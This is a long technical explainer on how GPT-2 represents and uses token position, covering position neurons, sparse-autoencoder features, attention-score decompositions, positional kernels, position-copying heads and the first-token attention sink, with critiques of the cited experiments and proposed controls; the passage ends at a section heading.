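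A neuron could be a leftover in a weaker sense if the model came to depend on it early in training and never learned a simpler solution that uses the table. Removing such a neuron would hurt performance, even though a model trained differently might have managed without it. An ablation could therefore show that GPT-2 uses its position neurons, but not that it needed to develop them.

### Positional features in sparse autoencoders

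Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to divide GPT-2's position signal into units. An SAE computes each feature much as an MLP layer computes a neuron, from a dot product, a bias and a threshold, but it is trained to represent each vector with few active features.

The study that found about 50 positional features in GPT-2 small's input could separate position from token exactly, because the stream at that point is just the sum of two table entries, a token vector and a position vector. The researchers ran the SAE on every combination of token and position, which came to about 6.4 million inputs for the 128 positions in its training texts. They could then hold the token fixed and vary the position, or the reverse.

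To rank the features, they averaged each one's activation over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and took the highest value at any position:

$$S_i = \max_t \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} f_i(v,t)$$

Here $f_i(v,t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ for token $v$ at position $t$. The scores fell rapidly after the first 50 or so features. The formula does not require activation to vary with position, so a feature that was equally active everywhere would also score highly. The researchers' plots of the curves were therefore important, because they showed that each curve had a single short peak. For any token, a few strong features stayed active at every position, while the weaker positional features replaced one another along the text.

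Beyond the 128th position, the SAE's reconstructions were worse than random vectors of similar length. The positional features became active again, as if the tokens came much earlier in the text. Token features also fired on the wrong tokens. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also fired on the text fragment "leep". The SAE had not been trained on the later position vectors, so it had no features for them and had not learned to stop them from activating its existing features. GPT-2 itself handles these positions normally.

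### Does GPT-2 use these segments?

An SAE would probably cut a smooth curve into segments whether or not the model used them. Suppose $n$ features of unit length are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and training penalizes the sum of their activations. Reconstructing a point halfway between two neighbouring features takes activations that sum to $1/\cos(180°/n)$, which is 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight and 1.002 with fifty. Extra features always reduce the penalty, even if every later layer reads only the circle's two coordinates.

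GPT-2's neurons divide position differently from the SAE's features. The oscillatory neurons switch on several times in a text, and those with a single threshold may stay on for hundreds of positions. This difference could partly be due to the SAE's short training texts. A feature that reads one direction in the plane of a circle peaks once if the texts cover less than a full turn, and again if they continue. Some of the SAE's local features could therefore be the beginning of an oscillatory curve, which would also help explain why they came back on after the 128th position. However, in OpenAI's models roughly the first hundred position vectors stray from the helix, so most of what this SAE learned about position lies off the main curve.

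SAEs trained deeper in the same model gave different results. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined several SAEs of different sizes and training methods at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In every one, the two most frequently active features were positional. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the text. The other was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning, excluding the first position. A third feature responded to the first position, with a typical activation between 14.6 and 14.8. It also fired weakly on many later tokens, which the paper attributes to interference.

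These two broad features look more like a steady slope with position than a set of segments. They were probably even broader than they appeared, because the SAEs kept only the strongest features at each token, which removed low activations. The layer and the training method both differ from the input study, so we can't tell which explains the contrast. But an SAE can describe position in GPT-2 with features other than local segments.

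Engels and colleagues found circular features for times in language models. A list of labelled segments would hide that circular arrangement, just as it hides the curve that positions form. To test whether GPT-2 uses the segments, one could compare how two equally large changes to a vector affect later layers. The first would move the vector a short way along the position curve, and the second would move it off the curve and activate a distant positional feature. If only the first affects later layers, the segments are just a convenient description of the curve.

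### Has anyone removed the position neurons?

Searches of arXiv found no paper that removes position neurons as a group and measures the effect. A blog or forum post may report such a test, but there is no published evidence on whether GPT-2 needs these neurons. Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons only as a whole class. Ran-Milo and colleagues came closer by altering the first MLP layer's response to position, but did not single out position neurons.

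*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) is a good model for the missing experiment. It ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their output weights feed into five induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding what followed the same token earlier. It then replaced the activations of the highest-ranked neurons with their averages. For comparison, it did the same to five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

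| Neurons replaced | Loss of induction, top-ranked neurons | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The matched sets make the 19.5% convincing because they rule out the possibility that removing any 1,000 neurons would have the same effect. But removing the first 100 had only a small effect, and Gurnee and colleagues plotted only about twenty position neurons in GPT-2 small. Removing so few might hardly change the average loss even if some heads depended on them. The experiment should therefore also measure the loss at each position and the attention patterns of individual heads.

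Three different replacements could separate most of the explanations above. Each would need matched random neurons for comparison.

| Replacement | What changes | What a higher loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation becomes the neuron's average at that position | The neurons no longer respond to text | Their response to content matters |
| Each activation becomes the neuron's average over all positions | They no longer respond to text or position | If the loss is higher than with position averages, the model uses their position signal |
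| The neurons' average outputs move into the position table | The signal also reaches earlier layers | If the loss is higher than with position averages, keeping the signal out of those layers matters |

Even if none of the replacements raised the loss, the neurons could still be doing something that other parts of GPT-2 can also do. The table supplies position whatever happens to the neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that such parallel routes complicate ablation studies. Moving the signal into the table could instead make the neurons look more necessary than they are. GPT-2's early layers never learned to use the signal there, so the move would probably do some damage even if a model trained that way from the start would perform just as well. A short period of further training after the move would show how much of the damage is permanent.

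## How do attention heads use positional directions?

Attention heads have the most obvious need for positional information, because they are the only components that move information from one token to another. Position can affect a head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies.

### Four terms in one attention score

In the first layer, queries and keys come from the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Leave LayerNorm and the biases aside, and let $M = W_Q W_K^\top$. The dot product of a query and a key then splits into four terms:

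$$q_i \cdot k_j = e_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

| Term | Invented example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Token with token | "chased" favours nouns, wherever they stand |
| Token with position | A full stop favours the start of the text, whatever stands there |
| Position with token | Tokens late in the text favour names |
| Position with position | Every token favours the one before it |

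For a given query, the key bias adds the same amount to every key's score, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias raises the scores of keys from certain tokens and positions, regardless of the query.

A two-dimensional example shows how the last term can make a head attend to the previous token. Suppose the first four positions have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each a quarter-turn from the one before, and $M$ turns a vector back by a quarter-turn and multiplies it by 4. At the fourth position, $p_4 M$ is (−4, 0). Its dot products with the four position vectors are −4, 0, 4 and 0, and the softmax of these gives the third position 96% of the attention. If the token-with-token term adds 4 to the second token's score, the second and third tokens each get about half of the attention.

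In later layers, the residual stream contains more than a token vector plus a row of the table. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) extend the expansion to these layers. They subtract the global mean, then use each layer's positional means as the position part and the remainder as the token part. In their examples, the position-with-position term dominates in a head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the token-with-token term dominates in heads that attend to identical tokens or to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. They conclude that induction heads match tokens and do not rely on memorized distances.

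Song and Zhong also found that in many heads $M$ is roughly the sum of two parts. One acts within about 20 of the main position directions, and the other is diagonal and strengthens or weakens matches between similar tokens. If $M$ were exactly this sum, the diagonal values were equal, and token vectors were perpendicular to position vectors, both mixed terms would be zero. Perpendicular vectors alone would not guarantee this, because $M$ could still turn a position vector towards a token vector.

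### Averaging the position table

Attention heads could use GPT-2's position table to find the previous token by its exact position, as in the four-position example. One can test whether they do this by averaging the table's rows in groups. With groups of ten, ten neighbouring positions all get the mean of their ten vectors, so the position-with-position term from the table no longer distinguishes between them.

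GPT-2's output barely changes with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance starts to break down only at around 50 or 100. When asked to repeat a phrase, it still gives the correct next word more than 99% of the probability, even when another word from the phrase would be correct in a different order.

Averaging the table also barely changes the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, which attend mainly to the previous token (L2H2 is head 2 in layer 2, counting both from 0). L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much. Two heads in the first layer, L0H4 and L0H7, change noticeably, however.

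This rules out L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 finding the previous token by comparing exact rows of the table. When each group of ten consecutive tokens shares a position vector, the previous token has the same vector as the current one nine times out of ten. The heads could still use the table for approximate position, or use a finer signal that earlier layers compute.

Such a signal is easy to measure with a text of one token repeated 1,024 times. Any variation in the residual stream then comes from position, so subtracting the average vector leaves only the position signal. At layer 2, this signal forms a helix in nearly the same three directions as the table's helix (8 to 10 degrees away), but with a different shape. The signal includes what attention has added, unlike the effective positional encoding in Ran-Milo and colleagues' swap experiment.

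Averaging this later signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 severely damages the head's previous-token pattern. The early previous-token heads therefore depend on fine distinctions between positions, but the layers before them can supply these distinctions even when the table lacks them.

The causal mask is a likely source. If a head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, the first token's share falls from 1/100 at the 100th position to 1/101 at the next, regardless of what the table contains. Position neurons could also contribute, since they are concentrated in layers 0 to 2, but these experiments do not separate the effects of attention and MLP layers. Multiplying a position neuron's output weights by L2H2's key matrix would show how strongly the neuron can affect the head's keys.

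### How the early heads find the previous token

L2H2 uses this signal to attend to the previous token. Before masking, its attention scores near the current token increase with the key's position, but the current token itself scores much lower than its neighbours. The mask then removes all tokens after the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

Suppose attention scores rise by 1.2 with each position, and the current token's score drops by 4 because it matches itself. The previous token then gets about 67% of the attention, the one before it 20%, and the current token 4%. This is close to the two-to-one ratio for L3H3.

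In the expansion, the position-position term produces the rise and the token-token term produces the drop. A negative diagonal part in $M$, like the one Song and Zhong describe, could cause this drop. If this account is right, the head should fail when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token's score then also falls by 4. In the example, its share of attention falls from 67% to under 4%. Repeated tokens do disturb the previous-token pattern in GPT-2.

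This method also makes a slow helix much more useful. The score changes fastest from one position to the next when the query points along the curve. If the helix turns once every 500 positions, an amplitude of about 183 then gives one token ten times the weight of its neighbour, whereas matching a single point would need an amplitude of 29,000. But this works only for the token at the edge of the mask, so it wouldn't help a head find the token five places back.

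L4H11 works differently. Its scores peak at the previous token as well as dropping at the current one. It most likely combines information from at least six earlier heads, including L2H2 and L3H3, which have already copied something about the previous token to the current position. Averaging the position signal just before L4H11 does little damage, as this explanation predicts.

Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 also disrupts L4H11, even with the position table intact. L4H11 therefore depends on attention to the previous token in earlier layers. The experiment doesn't show which heads matter, because it blocks this attention in both the heads that attend broadly and the early previous-token heads.

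L4H11 helps later induction heads. In one prompt, GPT-2 predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability because "ninja turtle" occurred earlier. Redirecting L4H11's attention to link "ninja" with "pirate" and doubling the head's output raises the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowers that of "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, probably because earlier heads still supply the correct link.

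### Does position alone pick out the attended token?

Song and Zhong computed the position-with-position term separately for every head in GPT-2, using the positional means plus the global mean. For each query, they found the highest-scoring key among the current and earlier positions. In more than 43% of heads, or about 62 of 144, that key was at the query's own position for over 80% of queries. Most of these heads were in the early layers.

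The test checks for a peak at the current position, so it cannot identify a previous-token head. But the result fits the account of L2H2, in which position directs the most attention to the current token and the next most to the previous token, until the token match removes the current one. The result also doesn't conflict with the averaging experiment, because positional means in later layers include everything added by earlier layers.

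Song and Zhong argue that local attention follows from the smoothness of the positional means. If the score changes smoothly and peaks at the current position, nearby tokens must also score highly. That is correct, but the range of the attention depends on how steeply the score falls. If it falls by 1.2 per position, most of the attention goes to the nearest token, while a fall of 0.01 per position spreads the attention over a hundred tokens or more.

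The figure of 43% also needs a baseline. On a slowly varying curve, the position-with-position score may rise or fall over the whole allowed range, with its maximum at one end. If rises and falls were equally likely, around half of the heads would pass the test. Running the test on random matrices of the same rank as $M$ would show how many heads pass without any training for local attention.

### Positional kernels

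A more informative description of a head is its preference across all positions, which *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) calls its positional kernel. The kernel shows how the head would distribute its attention if all tokens were the same. Gibson worked out the kernels for the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the position and token vectors are known exactly.

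LayerNorm is the main obstacle, because it divides the sum of the two vectors by a length that depends on both. For a query at position $n$, Gibson approximates the key at position $i$ as the sum of a content part $E$ and a position part $P$:

$$E_{n,i} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,(e_i + p_n)W_K}{|e_i + p_n|}, \qquad P_{n,i} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,(p_i - p_n)W_K}{\sqrt{|p_i|^2 + C^2}}$$

Here $d$ is 768 and $C$ is a typical length for a token vector. The content part is the key the token would have at the query's position, and the position part is the adjustment to that key for the token's actual position.

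The approximation assumes that position vectors change length slowly and are nearly perpendicular to token vectors. It is most accurate close to the query, where $p_i - p_n$ is small, and most heads in the first layer attend mainly to the last 50 tokens. Gibson tested the approximation on 100 web texts for the six heads used in the rest of the analysis. The approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different positions.

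Once the key is a sum, the exponential in the softmax turns it into a product:

$$A_{ni} \approx \frac{\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}\;\mathrm{content}_{n,i}}{\sum_{m \le n}\mathrm{pos}_{n,m}\;\mathrm{content}_{n,m}}$$

The factor $\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}$ is the positional kernel, the softmax of $q_n \cdot P_{n,i}/\sqrt{d_h}$ over the positions up to $n$. The content factor is $\exp(q_n \cdot E_{n,i}/\sqrt{d_h})$. Suppose the kernel gives three tokens 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their content factors are 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.5, and dividing them by their sum gives attention weights of 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26.

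The query includes both the current token and its position, so the kernel combines the token-with-position and position-with-position terms. Gibson found that the kernel depends only weakly on the current token, which suggests that the token-with-position term has little effect on the shape of these kernels.

The kernels in the first layer have three shapes. Some heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, some have a preference that decays slowly with distance, and some spread their attention almost evenly. Each kernel tends to keep its shape as the query moves along the text, so these heads behave roughly as if they used relative position, although GPT-2's table supplies only absolute positions. L0H4 and L0H7, which changed most when the table was averaged, are not among the six slowly decaying heads that Gibson studied in detail.

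### What the broad heads compute

A broad kernel simplifies a head's output by making the denominator in the attention formula more stable. The denominator is a weighted average of the content factors, and averaging over many tokens cancels much of their variation. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the typical fluctuation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is 0.2 for a kernel that weights 5 tokens equally and 0.01 for one that weights 100 tokens equally, so the typical fluctuation is about 4.5 times smaller for the broader kernel.

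Words in real text are not drawn independently, but the denominators are still moderately stable within a text. They can differ between kinds of text, especially for heads that emphasize common words such as "the" and "of". Program code, which contains few of these words, is a clear outlier.

If the denominators are treated as constants, the combined output of the six heads becomes a weighted sum over the surrounding words, in which nearby words count for more. Gibson took the constants from a single "calibration text" and calculated from the weights how much each vocabulary entry would raise or lower the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer. The calculation revealed hundreds of context-sensitive neurons, which respond to the general character of the surrounding text.

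Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "centre" and "London" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson's method can find neurons that a search for strong activations on that text would miss. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or program code.

Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the predicted and true contributions of the six heads was about 0.95. This correlation covers only part of each neuron's input, and Gibson put the word "the" at the current position in every comparison. The prediction was less accurate for unusual texts. For instance, it consistently underestimated how strongly the Bible would drive a neuron that responds to religious writing.

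A neuron can depend on positional attention without being a position neuron. Position determines how much each surrounding word contributes to such a neuron's activation, but the activation reflects the text rather than the token's place in it.

The method depends on separating position from content, which rotary encoding makes harder. With an additive position vector, the same query favours one token over another by nearly the same factor wherever the two tokens appear as keys, but rotary encoding can make that factor depend on position. Gibson gives the example of a head that attends to duplicate tokens at even positions and acts as an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule out similar behaviour. Schemes that add a distance-dependent number to each attention score are easier to analyze than GPT-2 because that number never passes through LayerNorm.

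### Heads that copy position

Attention heads can write position into the residual stream as well as use it to decide where to attend. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that depend strongly on context. They compared each head's output with a prediction that is based on average attention between pairs of tokens and ignores word order. Of the twenty heads that departed furthest from this prediction, five were positional heads of this kind: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7.

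To isolate the positional part, Adler and colleagues subtracted each head's average output for the current token. A smooth function of position explained 90% to 99% of the remaining variance in the positional heads. A linear function of the current position's row in the table explained 56% to 67% of the remaining variance in the layer-1 heads that they classify as carriers of position, and at most 13% in the other layer-1 heads.

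L1H2 and L1H10 attend to ordinary tokens and, according to Adler and colleagues, copy an absolute position tag from the token they attend to. The vector at position $j$ contains the position vector $p_j$, so a head attending to $j$ can use its value and output matrices to turn $p_j$ into $p_j W_V W_O$, then add this, scaled by the attention weight, to the residual stream at the current position.

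The main alternative is that the heads write the distance between the two tokens. L1H2 usually attends to the previous token, so a record of distance would hardly change along the text, but its output varies strongly with absolute position. L1H10 allows a better test because it attends to tokens from 0 to 161 positions back. Distance explains 26% of the variance in its output, the row of the table explains 66%, and adding distance to the row explains nothing more.

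This is good evidence against a distance code, but weaker evidence for copying from the attended token, because the regression used the current token's position rather than the attended token's. The two positions are nearly the same for L1H2, but L1H10 spreads its attention widely. It may therefore write an average of many position vectors, which would also change with the current token's position. Predicting L1H10's output from the attention-weighted average of those vectors would test copying more directly.

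The regression also cannot show that the heads reproduce the table's code. The analysis covers about 184 positions and each row has 768 coordinates, so an unrestricted linear function of the rows could fit almost any function of position. This makes it odd that the rows explain less variance than the smooth function does. Restricting the regression or scoring it on new text could produce this gap, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The contrast with the other heads still shows that position accounts for an unusually large part of the carriers' output.

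### Why decoding position does not identify a carrier

A linear probe can recover position from the outputs of many heads that Adler and colleagues do not count as carriers. From L2H1's output, the probe explains 56% of the variance in position, compared with about 67% for the five positional heads. But the table's rows explain at most 4% of the variance in L2H1's output.

Probe accuracy and the share of a head's output variance explained by position measure different things. Suppose a head's output has 100 coordinates with equal variance, where one follows position exactly and the other 99 depend on the text. A probe can recover position perfectly from that one coordinate, although position accounts for only 1% of the output's variance. A search based on probes would label too many heads as positional. The share of variance is a better criterion, though it doesn't show whether later layers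 use the positional information.

### The BOS gate

L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend most strongly to the BOS token at 90% to 100% of positions. The BOS token's value vector is always the same, so it contains no information about the current token's position. The heads' output depends on position because the amount of attention on BOS varies with position.

If $a(i)$ is the attention that a head at position $i$ gives to BOS, its output is roughly

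$$a(i)\,v_{\mathrm{BOS}} + \big(1-a(i)\big)\,\bar v_i$$

where $v_{\mathrm{BOS}}$ is the BOS token's fixed contribution and $\bar v_i$ is the average contribution of the other tokens. Suppose $v_{\mathrm{BOS}}$ is (2, 0) and the others average (0, 1). If attention on BOS falls from 0.9 early in the text to 0.6 later, the output moves from (1.8, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.4). The query's position has changed the output without the head copying a position vector from anywhere.

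Adler and colleagues call this mechanism a gate. They say in the main text that these heads move the position of BOS, but the more detailed appendix shows that the heads copy no positional information from BOS. The table gives the appendix's measurements for each head.

| Head | Attention on BOS as position increases | Variance in BOS attention explained by position vectors | Output variance explained by BOS attention alone |
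|---|---|---|---|
| L1H3 | Falls | 0.996 | 0.36 |
| L1H8 | Falls | 0.935 | 0.23 |
| L2H7 | Rises | 0.911 | 0.41 |

Position almost completely determines how far the gate is open, but the gate alone explains less than half of the output's variance. Adler and colleagues attribute the rest of the positional output to the remaining attention on nearby tokens, which also shifts along the text. For these heads, absolute position is inseparable from distance to the attended token, because the distance to BOS is an absolute position.

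Attention heads often attend to the first position, and the gate uses this pattern regardless of why it arises. A head that seems idle because it mostly attends to BOS may still be writing a position signal.

### A second position code

The five heads write a second version of position into mostly new directions, rather than simply amplifying the original position vectors. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the table's variance over the positions tested, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of each head's positional output lies in them. The outputs are 0.97 to 1.90 times as long as the original vectors.

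This seems to conflict with the repeated-token measurements, in which the main position directions at layer 2 were close to the table's. Both can be true if the first layer has already enlarged the signal in the original directions enough that it still dominates after these heads add their own. This is plausible because the positional means grow with depth.

L1H2 and L1H10 write into largely the same new directions, while L1H8 and L2H7 share almost none. In each gated head, the signal follows a smooth curve in about two dimensions, much like the one in the original table. Adler and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the new directions let later heads read position without picking up token content, and that each head can stretch or compress the position scale for the components that read it. A similar explanation for strong position neurons is that they may provide a cleaner signal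 than the table.

Adler and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses the second code by removing 20 directions from the five heads' outputs. These directions account for 88% of the variance in the heads' combined output. They left the original position vectors in place.

| Removed component | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| The 20 directions, from the five positional heads | 0.0117 |
| The same 20 directions, from other layer-1 heads | 0.0003 |
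| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

Adler and colleagues emphasize that the loss rose 38 times as much as when they removed the same directions from other heads. But they chose those heads because they write little into these directions, so a small effect was likely. The loss rose only about 11 times as much as when they removed random directions. Even this comparison favors their result, because the main intervention removed far more of the output than removing 20 random directions out of 768, which would hold only about 2.6% of it on average. A fairer control would remove an equally large part of the output that doesn't depend on position.

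The loss rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers, the largest increase, and by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word. It fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. Adler and colleagues conclude that the second code helps GPT-2 continue sequences such as numbered lists, rather than assemble words from their pieces. Overall, the loss rose by 0.0117, which raises perplexity by about 1.2%, so the code is useful on average but GPT-2 can do nearly as well without it.

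The intervention changed attention patterns most in layer 2, and the effect weakened with depth. Layer 2 contains L2H2 and L2H4, two of the early previous-token heads, which need a finer position signal than the averaged table provides. If they get this signal from the four positional heads in layer 1, removing the second code should specifically weaken their attention to the previous token.

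## How does the first position become an attention sink?

Heads such as L1H3 can write position by varying their attention to the BOS token because that token already gets a large share of attention in GPT-2. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) described GPT-2's first token as a "null token" for attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues have since explained much of how it gets this role. On their account, the first MLP layer turns the first row of the positional table into a vector with a few very large coordinates. Later heads have a learned query bias that matches keys with those coordinates, which raises the first position's attention score for every query.

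### A bonus in the attention score

With the learned biases written out, the dot product of a query and a key has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_iW_q)\cdot(x_jW_k) + (x_iW_q)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The softmax cancels the terms that contain $b_K$. The first term depends on both tokens. The remaining term depends only on the token at position $j$:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k)$$

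A token with a large $\Delta_j$ gets a higher attention score from every later token. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed $\Delta_j$ in layers 4 to 11, counting from 1, and found that it was much larger at the first position than anywhere else.

In a short text, the bonus doesn't have to be very large. Suppose a token can attend to 30 positions, and all the scores are equal except the first position's, which is 3.6 higher. The first position then gets 56% of the attention. With 1,000 positions, the same bonus would give it only about 3.5%. A sink that lasts through GPT-2's whole window would need a larger bonus or lower scores at most other tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues report qualitatively equivalent results for other text lengths, but give figures only for 40 tokens.

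### Where the large coordinates come from

In symbols, the effective positional encoding (EPE) that Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped is

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i)$$

At the first position, three of the EPE's 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation was calculated across all 768 coordinates, those three must account for at least 88% of the variance.

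Outliers like these are called massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In GPT-2, they found them only at the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero in one layer made perplexity infinite, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. Later layers therefore depend on these activations being present, but very little on their exact values in a particular text.

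LayerNorm makes a token with massive activations look nearly the same in every text. If one coordinate is far larger than the other 767, LayerNorm brings it to about $\sqrt{767} \approx 27.7$ and shrinks the others almost to zero. If a head's query bias, multiplied back through its key matrix, has a weight of 1 on that coordinate, the first position's bonus is about 27.7, or 3.5 after division by $\sqrt{64}$. This is close to the bonus in the 30-token example.

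The trained weights match in this way. Across heads in layers 4 to 11, $b_Q W_k^\top$ tends to be largest at the three outlier coordinates. The projected vector $\mathrm{EPE}_1 W_k$ points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the corresponding vectors for other positions point somewhat away from it.

Because the EPE leaves out the token, Ran-Milo and colleagues also measured what the position vector contributes when a token is present:

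$$N_i = \big[x_i^{(0)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(x_i^{(0)})\big] - \big[e_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(e_i)\big]$$

The median cosine similarity between $N_i$ and $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. At the first position, the same three coordinates dominate both vectors in similar proportions, so the vectors would be nearly parallel even if the other 765 coordinates differed. When the comparison included the first layer's attention and normalization, the median at the first position fell to 0.76. The EPE therefore approximates the position signal well but does not exactly match what the first layer adds.

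### Does the first MLP layer do most of the work?

Dial (2025), in *the curious case of the bos token*, slightly increased the largest of these coordinates, 447, at the first position in GPT-2 small, just after normalization. In layers 4 to 11, this raised attention to the BOS token for 99.9% of the combinations of head and position in a short prompt. This supports the idea that later heads read the coordinate consistently.

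Dial's measurements of where the coordinate grows are harder to reconcile with Ran-Milo and colleagues' account. The coordinate reaches about 3,000, and the MLP in layer 2 produces most of the increase. Dial seems to count layers from 0, so this would be the third MLP layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that later MLP layers also process the position signal, but more weakly.

Both accounts could still be right if the first layer marks the first position and the third amplifies the mark. LayerNorm would limit the effect of this amplification, because once a few coordinates dominate a vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized result. Skipping one MLP layer at a time would show which layers the sink depends on, but Ran-Milo and colleagues only skipped all of them at once.

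### What the interventions changed

Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 texts of 40 tokens each for their swap experiment, 100 each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). The table compares the two swaps with seven other interventions on the same measure, the average attention to the first position from the second half of the text in layers 4 to 11.

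| Intervention | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second at the input | 0.017 |
| Swap the EPEs of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors after the first MLP layer | 0.557 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Skip every MLP layer | 0.283 |
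| Set the BOS token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first position would get an average of 0.034. Swapping the EPEs therefore removes the sink completely by this measure, while removing the query bias leaves the first position with about seven times that average. The query bias and the MLP layers are necessary only for a sink of the usual strength, although Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component necessary.

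The result for the BOS embedding shows that the sink does not depend on which token comes first. This makes sense for GPT-2, which uses the same token ID for BOS and end-of-sequence (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025). That token is therefore an unreliable sign of the first position, unlike the first row of the positional table, which is used only there.

The three large coordinates probably carry only part of the query bias's effect on the sink. Zeroing their key weights leaves the sink at 0.367, while removing the bias leaves it at 0.251. If the bias acted only through those coordinates, zeroing their key weights should weaken the sink at least as much as removing the bias, unless the rest of the query opposed the sink there.

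Part of the sink that remains without the bias may come from a component that the queries share. In a short prompt, Dial found that the residual-stream vectors at different positions often had cosine similarities above 0.5. Multiplying such vectors by $W_q$ gives queries with a shared component, which acts much like a bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention that a constant feature could replace a missing query bias in other models, but they did not identify what supports the remaining sink in GPT-2. Setting each head's average query to zero, rather than only the learned bias, would test this explanation.

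Skipping every MLP layer leaves far more attention on the first position than swapping the EPEs does. Without MLP layers, no position has a processed signal. The swap gives the second position the signal that used to mark the first, so the second position can draw attention away from the first. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the sink moves with the signal, although their averages cover only attention on the first position.

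### Why does replacing the position vector remove the sink when swapping it does not?

Replacing the first position vector with the second at the input prevents the first MLP layer from receiving the vector that makes it produce the large coordinates. The swap of raw position vectors happens after the layer has produced those coordinates.

In the appendix, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the swap as follows. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the first MLP layer's outputs at the first two positions, and let $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ be unit vectors in the directions to swap. For one test these are the directions of the EPEs, and for the other they are the directions of the raw position vectors. The swap measures how much of $m_1$ lies along $\hat u_1$ and exchanges that amount between the two directions:

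$$\alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1, \qquad m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\hat u_1 + \alpha\hat u_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha\hat u_1 - \alpha\hat u_2$$

Suppose $m_1$ is (100, 3, 1), where 100 is the massive activation. If the EPE directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then $\alpha$ is 100, and the swap changes $m_1$ to (0, 103, 1), which removes the massive activation. If the raw directions are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), then $\alpha$ is only 1, and $m_1$ becomes (100, 4, 0). This keeps the massive activation, so the first position remains an attention sink for later heads.

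This explains the results, but it also makes the raw swap a weak control, because the swap barely changes anything if the raw vector's direction holds little of $m_1$. A better control would make a change as large as the EPE swap in some other direction. If the sink survived that, we could be more confident that the EPE swap removed the sink because of its direction and not just its size. The input replacement avoids this problem because it exchanges one ordinary row of the table for another, and it provides the best evidence that the first position vector starts the process.

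### How attention to BOS turns a head down

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something, but it can limit its effect by attending to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the BOS token serves this purpose. In one of the Stanford copies of GPT-2 medium, the median head's output from BOS is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens.

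Let the average output from other tokens have length 1. A head with 90% of its attention on BOS then produces an output of length at most about

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{19.4} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.15$$

When a head puts all of its attention on BOS, the length of its output is about 0.05. Any remaining attention keeps the same relative distribution over other tokens, so the head copies the same mixture of information, scaled down. The median is a poor guide to unusual heads, and heads that use the BOS vector to write position would need a larger output from it.

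Removing heads that attend mainly to BOS should then do little harm, which is what *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found. But *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads in Llama 2 that are dormant on some inputs and active on others, so a head whose removal causes only a small average loss may still matter in particular texts.

### Neurons that change attention to BOS

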